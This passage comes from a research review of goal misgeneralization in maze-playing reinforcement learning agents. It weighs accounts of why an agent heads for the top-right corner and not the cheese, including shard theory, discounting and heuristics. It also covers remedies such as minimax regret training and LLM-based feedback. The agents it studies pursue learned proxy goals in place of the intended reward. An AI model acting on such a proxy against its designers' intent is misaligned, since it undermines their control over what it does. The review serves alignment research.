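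| Heuristics without a goal, or failure to find the cheese | Drift to the top right unless a cue from the cheese takes over | Mainly the distance from mouse to cheese |

A corner goal alone explains the fixed-corner agent well. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues describe it as heading for the upper right corner. They accept that other goals might also fit its behaviour, since they only needed to show that a plausible proxy existed. The same explanation fails for the 5×5 agent. An agent whose only goal was the corner would take the branch to the cheese only by mistake, but the 5×5 agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of mazes with a fork.

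The 71.4% comes from mazes with no cheese in the top-right block, and in some of the example mazes the agent goes straight to cheese at the bottom. Both facts are evidence against one way to keep the explanation, which is to suppose that the agent goes to the top right first and looks for cheese once it is there, roughly as training required.

### Two fixed goals and a discount

A better alternative to shards gives the agent two goals and lets distance decide between them. When Grietzer and Turner first watched videos of the agent, they wondered whether time discounting could explain why it preferred nearby cheese. Suppose the cheese is worth $C$ and the corner is worth $K$, the same in every maze. If the cheese is $s$ steps from the fork and the corner is $k$ steps away, the agent should go to the cheese when

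$$C\,\gamma^{s} > K\,\gamma^{k}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In training it was 0.999, so a reward of 10 is worth $10 \times 0.999^{20} = 9.80$ when it is 20 steps away and 9.61 when it is 40 steps away. Twenty extra steps cost only 2% of the value. For path differences of up to 40 steps to change the agent's choice, the cheese and the corner would have to be within about 4% of each other in value, which would be quite a coincidence.

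This doesn't rule out the explanation, because the discount factor that best describes the trained agent may differ from the one used in training. With a discount factor of 0.95, the same reward would be worth 3.58 after 20 steps and 1.29 after 40, so path length would matter a great deal. Longer walks also give a slightly random policy more chances to go wrong. The strength of the path effect is therefore weak evidence against two fixed goals.

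Straight-line distance is harder to explain, because the formula doesn't include it. Grietzer and Turner illustrate this with two mazes in which the cheese is the same number of steps away but at different straight-line distances. A discounting agent with fixed goals should favour the cheese almost equally in both. If the real agent favoured it more when the straight-line distance was shorter, no choice of $C$, $K$ and $\gamma$ could explain that.

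They thought their data showed such an effect and that it seemed to rule out simple utility functions of this kind. But the effect of the straight-line distance from fork to cheese disappeared in the second batch of mazes, so it is too weak as evidence to rule them out.

The argument is stronger when it uses the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, which has the strongest statistical support of the three. The agent goes to the cheese more often when the cheese is near the corner, but a cheese goal of fixed value would be worth the same wherever the cheese is. The length of the walk to the corner doesn't explain this effect either, because discounting would make a nearby corner more attractive and so draw the agent away from the cheese. Two goals of fixed value therefore don't explain the agent's behaviour, even if the fork's straight-line distance to the cheese has no effect.

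Discounting might help explain one result the team hadn't expected. In regressions that include the other distances, the agent is more likely to get the cheese when the straight-line distance from the fork to the top-right 5×5 block is greater. The discounting formula includes only the number of steps to the corner, but a fork at a greater straight-line distance will often be more steps away too. Grietzer and Turner treat the result as an artefact, so it is weak support for discounting at best.

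If each goal gave a reward only once, and the agent had learned that reaching the cheese ends the episode, it could pursue both by visiting the corner first and then going back for the cheese. Suppose the corner is 20 steps from the fork and the cheese is 10. Going straight to the cheese is worth $0.990\,C$, while visiting the corner first is worth $0.980\,K + 0.951\,C$. The second plan is better unless the corner is worth less than about 4% of the cheese. But the mouse doesn't seem to make such round trips. When Trim and Grayston placed it in the corner of one maze, it was unlikely to head for the cheese.

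### A utility function that might still work

Grietzer and Turner also proposed a rival to their own preferred explanation. In this model, the agent receives some value on every turn, and more of it the closer it is to the top right. Being on the same square as the cheese adds a constant bonus. The agent discounts future value, and it doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game. One way to write this is

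$$U = \sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\left(\frac{1}{1+d_t} + b\,m_t\right)$$

where $d_t$ is the mouse's straight-line distance from the top-right square on turn $t$, $m_t$ is 1 if the mouse is on the cheese and 0 if not, and $b$ is the bonus. (They leave open whether the bonus comes once or on every turn. Here it comes on every turn.)

Suppose $b$ is 0.8. A mouse in the corner collects 1 per turn. It expects $0.8 + 1/3 = 1.13$ per turn from sitting on cheese two squares from the corner, so it should choose the cheese. If the cheese is ten squares from the corner, it expects $0.8 + 1/11 = 0.89$ and should choose the corner. Discounting makes the cheese less attractive when the walk to it is longer. The model therefore reproduces the direction of both well-supported effects with two adjustable numbers.

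This explanation depends on the agent not knowing that cheese ends the game. If it knew, it would also know that taking the cheese cuts off everything it could collect in the corner. The assumption is less strange than it sounds, because the network has no memory and never receives an image after an episode ends.

This model allows no separate effect of the straight-line distance from fork to cheese, so a better measurement that found one would count against it. It also implies that, with the training discount, the agent in the first example would pass up the cheese only if the walk to it were about 125 steps longer than the walk to the corner. Yet the team turned the agent away from cheese by rearranging corridors within about a quarter of a large maze, an area with fewer than 100 open squares. A steeper discount or two options of nearly equal value could explain that, but the same bonus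 and discount would then have to fit every other maze.

Seed 0 already fits this account poorly. The mouse settles on the right-hand side, well short of the corner, even though going further would bring it more value on every later turn. Steep discounting of future value might explain this if the route to the corner first led away from it.

A direct test would be to change the game so that the cheese no longer ends the episode. A mouse that followed this utility function would stay on the cheese, while one that received the bonus only once would move on to the corner. Grietzer and Turner didn't fit a model of this kind. They doubted that such models would match the data in detail, but thought they deserved a fair test.

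### Priorities that change along the way

Part of the case for shards concerns whether the agent is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that its priorities change as it moves through a maze even though it has learned nothing new. Grietzer and Turner weakly suspect that the 5×5 agent is systematically inconsistent in this way.

An agent that discounts by the same factor at every step avoids the problem. On the way to the fork, each step brings both the cheese and the corner one step closer, so both values rise by the same proportion and their ranking doesn't change. Once the agent turns towards the cheese, the cheese gets closer and the corner gets farther away, so the agent has more reason to continue with each step.

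If the pull towards the cheese depended on straight-line distance, the mouse could instead end up walking back and forth. Suppose the corridor to the cheese runs right past it on the other side of a wall, then bends away for ten squares before coming back. The pull would be strong beside the wall and weaker along the bend. The mouse might turn round on the bend, walk back until the pull was strong again, and turn round once more. One reader who answered TurnTrout's questions expected something like this, with the mouse caught between the top right and the cheese in an "awkward nash equilibrium".

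Finding an inconsistency in the mouse's priorities requires comparing its choices on at least two squares in the same maze. Data from decision squares can't reveal one, because they give only one choice per maze. If the mouse takes the branch to the cheese, its priorities may stay constant or may change three squares later. Even a complicated pattern of choices across many mazes fits an agent with a complicated but stable utility function.

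The arrow plots can be used to check for competing goals because they cover every open square. A clear sign would be an arrow at the fork pointing toward the cheese and another, farther along the same branch, pointing back. Arrows that lead to the cheese only from nearby squares, as in seed 89,109, aren't enough, because a consistent agent that slightly preferred the corner would also take cheese that was close by. Grietzer and Turner recommend the plots as evidence on this question but don't report a systematic search for such reversals.

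The distance from the cheese to the corner can't show whether the mouse has competing goals either, because it is the same wherever the mouse is. A single utility function could make cheese worth more near the corner, which would be odd but consistent. Here Grietzer and Turner argue instead that a utility function that values cheese by a strange mixture of distances would sound gerrymandered, and that describing the agent as a set of drives might be shorter and more natural. This argument is about which description is more useful, and both could fit the same agent.

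### The case for shards

Shard theory starts from what earned the agent its reward. In training, the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner usually separated only near the corner, so the agent made moves that clearly led to the cheese and not the corner when the cheese was close to both the mouse and the corner. Grietzer and Turner suspect that the agent generalised from these situations in a "soft" way. On their account, the cheese's closeness to the mouse and its closeness to the corner each make the agent more likely to go to the cheese, and each counts for more the better it matches what was typical in training.

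The competing-goals account explains why the cheese's distance from the corner affects the agent's behaviour even in mazes where the agent isn't rewarded for taking it into account. It also explains why the agent sometimes takes a long detour for cheese near the corner but ignores cheese only two steps off its route elsewhere. An account with fixed goals needs a special assumption for each of these observations.

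Shard theory has a more mixed record on predictions that few other accounts would make. Turner's advance prediction about straight-line distance to the cheese has only weak support. The team also expected the agent to be more likely to go for the cheese when the fork was close to the corner, but the regressions don't support this, and some suggest the opposite. The clearest success is the prediction that the cheese's closeness to the corner matters, but people predicted that without relying on shard theory.

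Grietzer and Turner also say that the agent's behaviour changes smoothly with the distances. Their regressions can't show this for any single maze. If the agent switched abruptly from cheese to corner at 6 squares in one maze and at 12 in another, the average rate of reaching the cheese over thousands of mazes would still fall gradually.

Another problem is that the theory is loose enough to fit almost any pattern of choices after the fact, because it allows a drive to be stronger in some situations than in others. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* notes that researchers have mostly explained shards through examples and lack a rigorous definition of what one would be inside a network. Grietzer and Turner call the shard-like description an underdeveloped hypothesis and put off strong conclusions until they understand the network better, which is more cautious than the conclusion by Mini and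 colleagues.

### Heuristics and plain failure

The agent's behaviour could depend on context without the agent having competing goals. One reader imagined a collection of filters that push the mouse away from the bottom left, pull it towards the top right, and steer it around walls. Another expected a signal that spreads out from the cheese and fades with distance, alongside a simple habit of going to the top right. Such an agent would follow its habit until a strong enough cue interrupted it, without ever weighing the cheese against the corner.

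*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* provides some support for this by testing the network in 15×15 mazes with no inner walls. Without cheese, the mouse clearly preferred the top right only when near an edge or another corner. In the middle, its direction looked arbitrary. Cheese in the top-right corner drew the mouse there decisively, though not from every square, and cheese elsewhere changed the mouse's preferred direction mainly in nearby squares. An agent with a clear goal of reaching the corner should have gone there from everywhere. But every training maze had inner walls, so the results may reflect how the network handles unfamiliar images more than how it behaves in ordinary mazes.

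The network is unlikely to be overlooking the cheese, which counts against the simplest version of this view, that the agent looks for the cheese and sometimes fails to find it. The same study used probes, which are simple statistical models that predict a fact from a layer's activations. The probes predicted whether the maze contained cheese with perfect accuracy at most layers, wherever the mouse was, and with about 90% accuracy at the final output. At the layer that Mini and colleagues edited, a single activation was enough for high accuracy, and a probe using 10,000 activations could also predict the straight-line distance between mouse and cheese, explaining 98% of the variation.

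The network may not use all the information that a probe can read from it, and even if it uses the cheese's location, it still has to work out a route. The agent learned long routes only towards the top right, so it may be worse at working out long routes in other directions. That could explain some of its failures in large mazes, but it can't explain why the agent passes up cheese two steps from the fork.

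The study also put cheese in the bottom-left corner and compared the network's activations with and without it as the mouse moved diagonally away. The difference was largest in the late layers, especially the fully connected layer that feeds the network's two outputs, and had mostly faded once the mouse was about four squares away. This suggests that the network detects the cheese everywhere, but that the cheese affects the late layers mainly at close range. Four squares can't be a general limit, though, because in other mazes the agent heads for much more distant cheese from the start.

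Heuristics and shards are hard to separate on this evidence. Grietzer and Turner describe shards as coalitions of heuristic submodules whose influence depends on the context. The remaining difference is whether a submodule steers the mouse towards an outcome or only triggers a movement. If it steers the mouse towards the cheese, the mouse should find a new route when the walls change, and a false cheese signal should send it to the false location through the corridors that lead there. Both happen fairly often, so it is reasonable to say that the agent has a cheese goal that operates in some situations. The evidence for a corner goal is weaker, because the mouse often stops short of the corner or heads for the top centre, and in a maze without walls it may not head for the corner at all.

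The answer may also depend on which part of the network one examines. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues found this in their CoinRun agent. The network's estimate of future reward was highest when the agent was at the end wall, and the coin made no noticeable difference to it. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it reached the wall 114 times and kept running right every time, away from the place where the estimate was highest. The network's reward estimate and its choice of actions had learned different proxies. If the same can happen in Maze, it may be a mistake to look for one set of goals for the entire network.

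### A formal test for goal-directed behaviour

Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues offer a definition that doesn't require looking inside the network. It follows earlier work by Orseau and colleagues on telling "agents", which pursue goals, from "devices", which follow fixed rules. For an observed path $\tau$, one computes two probabilities:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

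The mixture of agents averages over agents that each pursue some reward $R$, and the mixture of devices averages over unoptimised policies $d$. The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each candidate is before anyone sees the path. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new setting and its paths there are on average more probable under the mixture of agents than under the mixture of devices.

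They tried this out on a 20×20 grid with four possible moves. Each candidate agent has one square as its goal and heads for it with occasional random moves. Each device sees only what kind of cell is in front of it. The team wrote scripts to generate the paths:

| Scripted path | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, shortest path to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
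| Goal moved, shortest path to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| New start, random moves until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A lower number in the middle columns means a more probable path. The test correctly classifies the script that walks to the old place as goal-directed and the script that wanders as not goal-directed. The team designed the first script to resemble its maze agents but did not apply the test to the trained networks, and nobody else appears to have done so.

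The 5×5 agent would probably pass, since it often walks directly to the cheese or the corner, but this wouldn't show that it has two goals. The mixture contains an agent for every square, so a direct walk to any square looks goal-directed, even the one to the odd stopping place in seed 0. Beating the devices is also weak evidence of goals because they are so simple. A network full of visual heuristics would follow corridors far better than a rule that sees one cell ahead. The team acknowledges that useful weights are hard to choose and that the computation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments.

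Later work has developed similar measures. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) scores a policy by the ratio of its likelihoods under two ways of generating policies, one more goal-directed than the other. The score applies to a whole policy instead of separate paths, so in principle it could account for the agent's behaviour across many mazes.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) reports a result closer to the maze case. When the rewarded region was four squares long, the best policy consistently aimed for the same part of it. The policy did equally well on a utility function that counted only the nearer squares, and because fewer policies do well on that narrower function, doing well on it was stronger evidence of goal-directedness. As the region grew from one square to four, the best policy's goal-directedness score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, while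 its score with the goal left unspecified hardly changed (34.3 and 35.4). So even a policy that is perfect for its reward can look more like it is pursuing a narrower goal. The same could be true of an agent that learned to find cheese in a 5×5 block.

### Predictions made in advance

TurnTrout collected predictions before the team published its results, so that readers could later check what they had really expected. About half a dozen people answered in detail, one of whom had already talked to the team about the results. Their answers to the questions about behaviour and editing compare with the later evidence as follows:

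| Prediction | Stated probabilities | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The team will conclude that the policy combines a part that seeks cheese and a part that seeks the corner | 60%, 65%, 70%, 85% | It did |
| An edit can reduce cheese-getting by 90% and largely spare corner-getting | 66%, 70% | Probably true |
| Cheese is more likely when it is nearer the corner in a straight line | 90% | Supported |
| Cheese is more likely when it is nearer the corner by path | 92% | Not supported |
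| Cheese is more likely when it is nearer the fork by path | 73% | Supported |
| Cheese is more likely when it is nearer the fork in a straight line | 70% | Weak evidence |
| Cheese is more likely when the fork is nearer the corner in a straight line | 35% | Not supported |
| The path effect is only due to longer walks offering more chances for error | 40% | Contradicted by the edited mazes |

The last six rows come from one person, and each distance question was about one effect with the others held fixed. This person did well except on the path from cheese to corner, whose coefficient turned positive in the larger regressions. The edit in the second row was the cheese vector, which cut the median probability of a first step towards the cheese by about 96%. That probability isn't quite the same as the rate of getting the cheese, so the second row's prediction is only probably true.

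The question in the first row is what the team would conclude, so the answer depends partly on the team. One person refused to give a number and wrote "conclude what you want". A separate question was directly about the agent's goals and had three options: a single objective that the network plans for, several goals that depend on context, or something stranger than either. One reader gave these options probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%. The person who had refused the earlier question gave 0.5% to a single objective and 99% to something stranger, and said that the probability of several goals depended on the definition. A third respondent gave 80% to a single objective, but mentioned recent work on the Heist agent and may have answered after the results came out.

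Almost everyone who gave a clear answer in advance expected something other than a single objective, so they would not have been surprised that the corner alone doesn't explain the 5×5 agent's behaviour. Nobody can score the other two answers, several goals and something stranger, without a test that distinguishes them. The team's finding that the agent's goals are richer than cheese and corner could support either.

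The published averages show that the agent is better at reaching cheese outside the training region than several readers expected. One reader would have been surprised if the agent got more than 30% of the cheese in the parts of the maze farther from the top right. Another gave a 75% chance that in very large mazes the mouse would find fewer than a third of the cheeses in the top-left and bottom-right corners. The averages don't report those areas separately.

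TurnTrout also asked how often the agent's most likely move is the one that has the highest reward by its own estimate. One reader gave a 65% chance that the two would match at 95% or more of the forks, and another gave 15%. The answer would show whether the maze network's outputs disagree as they do in CoinRun, but the team left it out of its main write-up.

### Whether a stronger learner would just find the cheese

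Another objection is that the agent's behaviour may be mixed because the agent is weak. In the discussion of Grietzer and Turner's analysis, a reader asked whether a larger network with more training would learn an explicit path-finding algorithm such as Dijkstra's, which finds the shortest route between two points. The reader expected that as agents improve, it would become more accurate to describe them as simply pursuing the cheese than as collections of shards.

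Turner thought that an explicit search algorithm was basically ruled out without a substantial change to the architecture, because deep convolutional networks represent search very awkwardly. He also denied that the 5×5 agent was weak. It reached the cheese in nearly every training maze, and so did a network with only a quarter as many channels in each layer, so the 5×5 agent had more capacity than its training task required. He added that shard-like agents can still choose actions for their consequences, but he doubted that they search for the best way to achieve one fixed objective across all situations.

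The reader then proposed a test with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system that learns a model of its environment and uses it to train its policy. It consists of a world model, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The reader predicted that DreamerV3, trained on the same mazes, would learn faster and find the cheese more often in the test mazes. The two sides put their expectations like this:

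| Success rate in the test mazes | The reader | Turner |
|---|---|---|
| Above 69% | Expected | Would not be surprised |
| Above 90% | 50% | Would be somewhat surprised |
| Above 99% | 20% | Would be very surprised |

Turner gave no numerical odds. He didn't know DreamerV3 in detail and offered to read up on it if he and the reader disagreed enough to bet. He also said the case would be substantially different if DreamerV3 planned with its world model while choosing moves. The reader answered that it doesn't search through possible futures at that stage, although the actor does receive the world model's internal state.

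The reader's case is stronger than the odds alone suggest. To predict reward in the 5×5 training mazes, a world model has to learn that the mouse gets nothing in an empty corner and 10 at the cheese. A system that had learned this well would have good reason to go to cheese elsewhere. The best reason to share Turner's doubts is that the actor could still learn the same shortcuts as the existing agent, even if the world model predicted reward perfectly. The actor still trains on situations resembling the original mazes, where the routes to the cheese and the corner almost always coincide until the mouse is near the top right.

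The bet would also need a clearer definition of success. The 69% comes from mazes with a decision square. Over all random mazes, the existing agent may already reach the cheese about 85% of the time, so a score above 90% on those mazes would be a much smaller improvement. Nobody appears to have published the experiment. Turner thought it worth doing, but he didn't expect either result to provide much evidence about how well shard theory describes language models.

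## Changes to training that reduce corner-seeking

A stronger learner is one possible remedy for corner-seeking. A simpler one is to place the cheese away from the corner in some training mazes, as in the wider training regions, so that the agent gets less reward when it heads for the corner.

The researchers who set up the cheese experiment knew which proxy to break, because they had created it on purpose. In a more complicated environment, the designer may not know that a proxy exists, and the levels that would expose it may be so rare that a random sample contains hardly any. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested whether an algorithm can find such levels without knowing what the proxy is. (David Krueger, who suggested the wider training regions, is a co-author.)

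### Average reward and worst-case regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly and still get much less than the maximum reward. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, so training there never discourages corner-seeking.

Regret is the gap between the best reward that any policy could expect on a level and the reward that the current policy can expect there. For a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$, it is

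$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

where $V$ is the expected discounted reward. If walls cut the cheese off completely, the regret is zero, since no policy could have done better.

Suppose that 1% of the training levels are distinguishing and that the cheese is worth 1. Ignoring the discount, three policies compare like this:

| Policy | Average reward in training | Highest regret on any level |
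|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the corner | 0.99 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese in half of the distinguishing levels | 0.995 | 1 |
| Always goes to the cheese | 1.00 | 0 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning aims to maximise the average reward over the training levels. In practice it never reaches the exact maximum, and if it stops within 0.01 of it, it could end with any of the three policies. An agent that gives up corner-seeking gains at most 1%, and only two or three levels in a batch of 256 reward the change.

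Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the lowest worst-case regret:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\; G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a mix of levels that a second algorithm, the adversary, selects to maximise the agent's regret. Against a corner-seeking agent, the adversary would select only distinguishing levels, and the average regret would rise from 0.01 to 1. The mixed policy in the middle row does no better, because the adversary can pick the levels where it fails. The method could therefore also help with agents with mixed behaviour, such as the 5×5 agent.

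Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem about each objective. For the first, they show that if training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum average reward and the share of distinguishing levels is at most $\varepsilon$, then some policy counts as a success in training yet pursues the corner perfectly in the test levels. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on what the network learns most easily.

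Under the second objective, any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible value is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward on every mix of levels. The agent sees the whole maze, so a single policy could in principle act optimally in every maze, which makes the lowest possible worst-case regret zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of zero therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on the worst mix, and so on any other mix, including the test.

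The comparison is not quite even, because $\varepsilon$ measures an average over the training levels in one theorem and the worst case in the other. Getting within 0.01 of the optimum is much harder in the worst case than on average. The second theorem's guarantee applies only if training succeeds, which the theorem does not establish.

It also assumes that the designer's space of possible levels includes some that distinguish reaching the cheese from reaching the corner, and that the reward is correct in those levels. The second condition is easy to meet in the maze game, but a reward designed for typical situations may be wrong in unusual ones.

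The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see everything that matters, because there may be no single policy that does well on every level. If there isn't, worst-case regret has a minimum above zero. Once the agent reaches that minimum, the adversary samples only levels where regret can't fall any further, according to *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024). The cheese experiments avoid this problem because maze agents see the whole maze.

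### A new cheese maze

Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't retrain the Procgen agents. They wrote a new game called Cheese in the Corner, which keeps the idea but changes many details:

| | Procgen maze | Cheese in the Corner |
|---|---|---|
| Maze size | 3×3 to 25×25 | always 13×13 |
| Walls | no loops, every square reachable | each square is a wall with 25% probability |
| Mouse's start | bottom left | any open square |
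| Proxy | top-right corner | top-left corner |
| Input | colour image | separate grids for walls, mouse and cheese |
| Time limit | 500 steps | 128 steps |

Some of these changes probably make both goals easier to learn. The cheese is shown in its own grid, so the network doesn't have to pick it out of an image, and the corner is always in the same place.

The new mazes usually have more than one route between two squares, so a mouse can visit the corner and then go to the cheese. With a discount factor of 0.999, a 20-step detour would reduce its reward by only about 2%. Agents that scored badly must therefore have mostly failed to reach the cheese, not just taken a longer route to it.

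The cheese was in the corner in non-distinguishing levels and on a random open square in distinguishing levels. The team varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and included 0% and 100%. For each combination of share and method, they trained eight agents with the same learning algorithm and nearly the same network design as in the original experiment. They then tested the agents with the cheese in random places.

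### Three ways to choose levels

The simplest method, domain randomization, samples new levels from a fixed mix and trains on all of them. It represents ordinary training on average reward.

The second method, robust prioritized level replay (PLR), keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In some rounds it samples new levels, runs the agent on them without training, and keeps those with the highest estimated regret. In the other rounds it trains the agent on levels from the store and updates their regret estimates. As the agent masters a level, the regret for that level falls and other levels replace it. If a corner-seeking agent keeps missing the cheese in one kind of level, such levels accumulate in the store and make up a growing share of the training.

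The third method, ACCEL, does the same but also makes altered copies of the levels it trains on. Each copy gets 12 random edits, each of which adds a wall, removes a wall or moves the mouse's start. In the main experiments no edit moved the cheese, so ACCEL could make more versions of a distinguishing level but couldn't turn a corner level into one.

Both regret-based methods need an estimate of the best possible reward on each level. In one version, the team computed it exactly by finding the shortest path to the cheese. If the path has $d$ steps, the best possible reward is $0.999^{\,d-1}$. The other version uses the highest reward the agent has ever received on that level, which requires no knowledge of the game.

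### Results by share of distinguishing levels

With domain randomization, the agents sought the corner until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. They did well when the cheese was in the corner and reliably reached the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, so they weren't just incompetent. In CoinRun, Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues had prevented the problem by displacing the coin in only 2% of levels, so the necessary share evidently depends on the game.

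All the regret-based methods produced agents that went to the cheese when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. The best combination, ACCEL with the exact best reward, was robust at every share above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. If each of the 256 parallel environments gets one new level per round, the program samples about 1.6 million levels in a whole run, and only about 16 of them are distinguishing at that lowest share. ACCEL's ability to copy levels probably matters a great deal when distinguishing levels are so rare. PLR with the estimated best reward was the least robust of the regret-based methods.

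These methods take more computing time because they also run the agent on levels that they don't use for training. A run took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 40 for domain randomization. Training longer with domain randomization doesn't seem to close the gap. In a second game, where the cheese usually lies on a dish and the dish is the proxy, domain randomization was less robust at low shares after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

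Maximising regret also works better than a more obvious kind of worst-case training, in which the adversary picks the levels with the lowest reward. When the team tried this, mazes where the mouse couldn't reach the cheese made up about 80% of the store in most runs, compared with about 18% of randomly generated corner levels. The agents learned so little that they did badly even with the cheese in the corner. Maximising regret steers the adversary away from mazes that can't be solved, because their regret is zero.

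### Where the regret-based methods still fail

When the original training mix contained no distinguishing levels, none of the methods in the main experiments could find any, and the agents went to the corner. When the team let ACCEL's edits move the cheese to a random square, its store still filled with distinguishing levels, and the agents went to the cheese. These edits take the agent outside its original training levels, so the result is better evidence for varying levels widely than for choosing well among a fixed set.

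Even when the methods worked, the agents were not perfectly robust. The team tested one agent from each setting in a single maze with the cheese in 122 different places. Agents trained with more advanced methods or a higher share of distinguishing levels got the cheese in more of these places, but some, like the 5×5 agent, still pursued it in some positions and not in others. The team didn't analyse which features of a position matter.

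In another experiment, the distinguishing levels used in training always had the cheese in a block around the corner, while the other training levels had it on the corner square. Domain randomization did badly at every block size when the cheese could be anywhere in the test levels. The regret-based methods helped in some cases, which the theorem doesn't guarantee because their training mix never had cheese outside the block.

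The estimated best reward caused the worst failure in a third game, modelled on the earlier experiment with keys and chests, where training levels usually have few keys and many chests. ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it used this estimate. An agent rarely earns a high reward by chance in levels with only three chests, so the highest recorded reward is far below what is possible and the estimated regret is small.

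The same could happen with cheese. Suppose the cheese is 11 steps away, so the best possible reward is 0.99. If the agent has reached it at least once and now gets it in a tenth of its runs, the estimated regret is about 0.89. If the agent has never reached it, the highest reward so far is zero, and so is the estimated regret. If an agent always went to the corner, the estimate would therefore miss the levels that could correct it. The maze agents probably avoided this problem because their moves are partly random and the mazes are small enough for them to find the cheese by accident.

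### Newer scores for choosing levels

Researchers have continued to look for better ways to score levels, mainly to make agents more capable. One alternative is learnability, which is $p(1-p)$ for an agent that solves a level with probability $p$. It is highest for levels that the agent solves half the time. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts this score. Ignoring the discount again, the scores would rate a maze with displaced cheese as follows:

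| How often the agent gets the cheese | Exact regret | Regret from best run so far | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never so far | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% of runs | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 50% of runs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Always | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selecting mazes by learnability would favour those where the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner over those where it nearly always goes to the corner. This might still reduce corner-seeking, because an agent that improves on the selected mazes may start to get the cheese in others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that, at the time of writing, nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

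In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) argue that existing regret estimates miss the hardest levels. Their score compares the reward the agent received with the highest value that its own reward estimate assigned along the way. This score could work well for a corner-seeking agent, which would produce a large gap if it expected a reward in the corner and found nothing. But the reward estimate can be too optimistic about unsolvable levels, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved, which would include any maze where it has never reached the cheese.

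In tests on mazes where the agent sometimes needs a key to open a door, the score identified difficult levels better than earlier estimates did. These tests measure whether the agent can solve a maze, so they don't show whether using the score would prevent corner-seeking.

### Feedback from a language model

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used a language model to look for the proxy goal. They trained their own agents on the original Procgen maze game, with training regions from 1×1 to 10×10.

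The researchers paused training after two-thirds of a planned 75 million steps (the appendix gives the total as 50 million). They then gave GPT-4 Turbo written descriptions of 300 of the agent's runs and asked it where the agent might fail in other settings. In 80% of queries, the answer included the problem that the cheese and its location always went together. One published answer also lists moving walls, larger mazes, different starting points and fake cheese, but the researchers pursued only the problem with the cheese's location.

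Next, they ran the agent in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere and recorded 158 runs. They formed 1,800 pairs of runs from mazes of equal size and had GPT-4 pick the better run in each pair. It picked the second option more often than the first, so they showed it every pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

They used the answers to train a reward model, a small network that assigns a reward $R$ to each step. The model's probability that run 1 is better than run 2 is

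$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\sum_1 R}}{e^{\sum_1 R} + e^{\sum_2 R}}$$

where each sum covers all the steps of one run. If the total for run 1 is 2 points higher, the probability is about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities match GPT-4's answers as closely as possible. Finally, the agent finished its training in the original mazes, with the reward model in place of the game's reward.

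The agent never trained in mazes with cheese outside its training region, but the reward model did use runs from such mazes. Nait El Barj and Sautory had in mind a designer who can observe the agent in new settings but can't train it there or doesn't have the true reward for them.

Compared with ordinary training, the method raised the reward in test mazes for seven region sizes (2 to 7 and 9) and made no difference for the other three. Reward in the training mazes stayed at the maximum. The gain was largest for the 4×4 region and absent for the 1×1 region, where no reward computed in the training mazes can favour one goal over the other. With large regions, ordinary training already produced agents that usually reached the cheese. Nait El Barj and Sautory also tried an equal blend of the two rewards, but it brought no improvement for regions smaller than 4×4.

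They think the method works because the reward model penalises the agent for going to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to the language model. The game state shows exactly which runs reached the cheese, and a reward model trained on those facts might have done as well or better. GPT-4 was wrong about whether a run reached the cheese in 23 of 100 cases. The comparison also seems to use one pair of agents per region size, and other maze experiments have found large differences between training runs. Still, it found seven gains and no losses, which is more convincing than any single gain would be.

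GPT-4 judged runs much better than it solved mazes. It solved 10% of 50 mazes that each needed at most three moves. Nait El Barj and Sautory see this as a hopeful sign that a model can supervise an agent at a task it can't do itself. The study dates from January 2024, and newer language models would probably judge the runs more accurately. But better judgement wouldn't help with the 1×1 region, because the limit there comes from the training mazes.

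### Correcting an agent after it has learned the proxy

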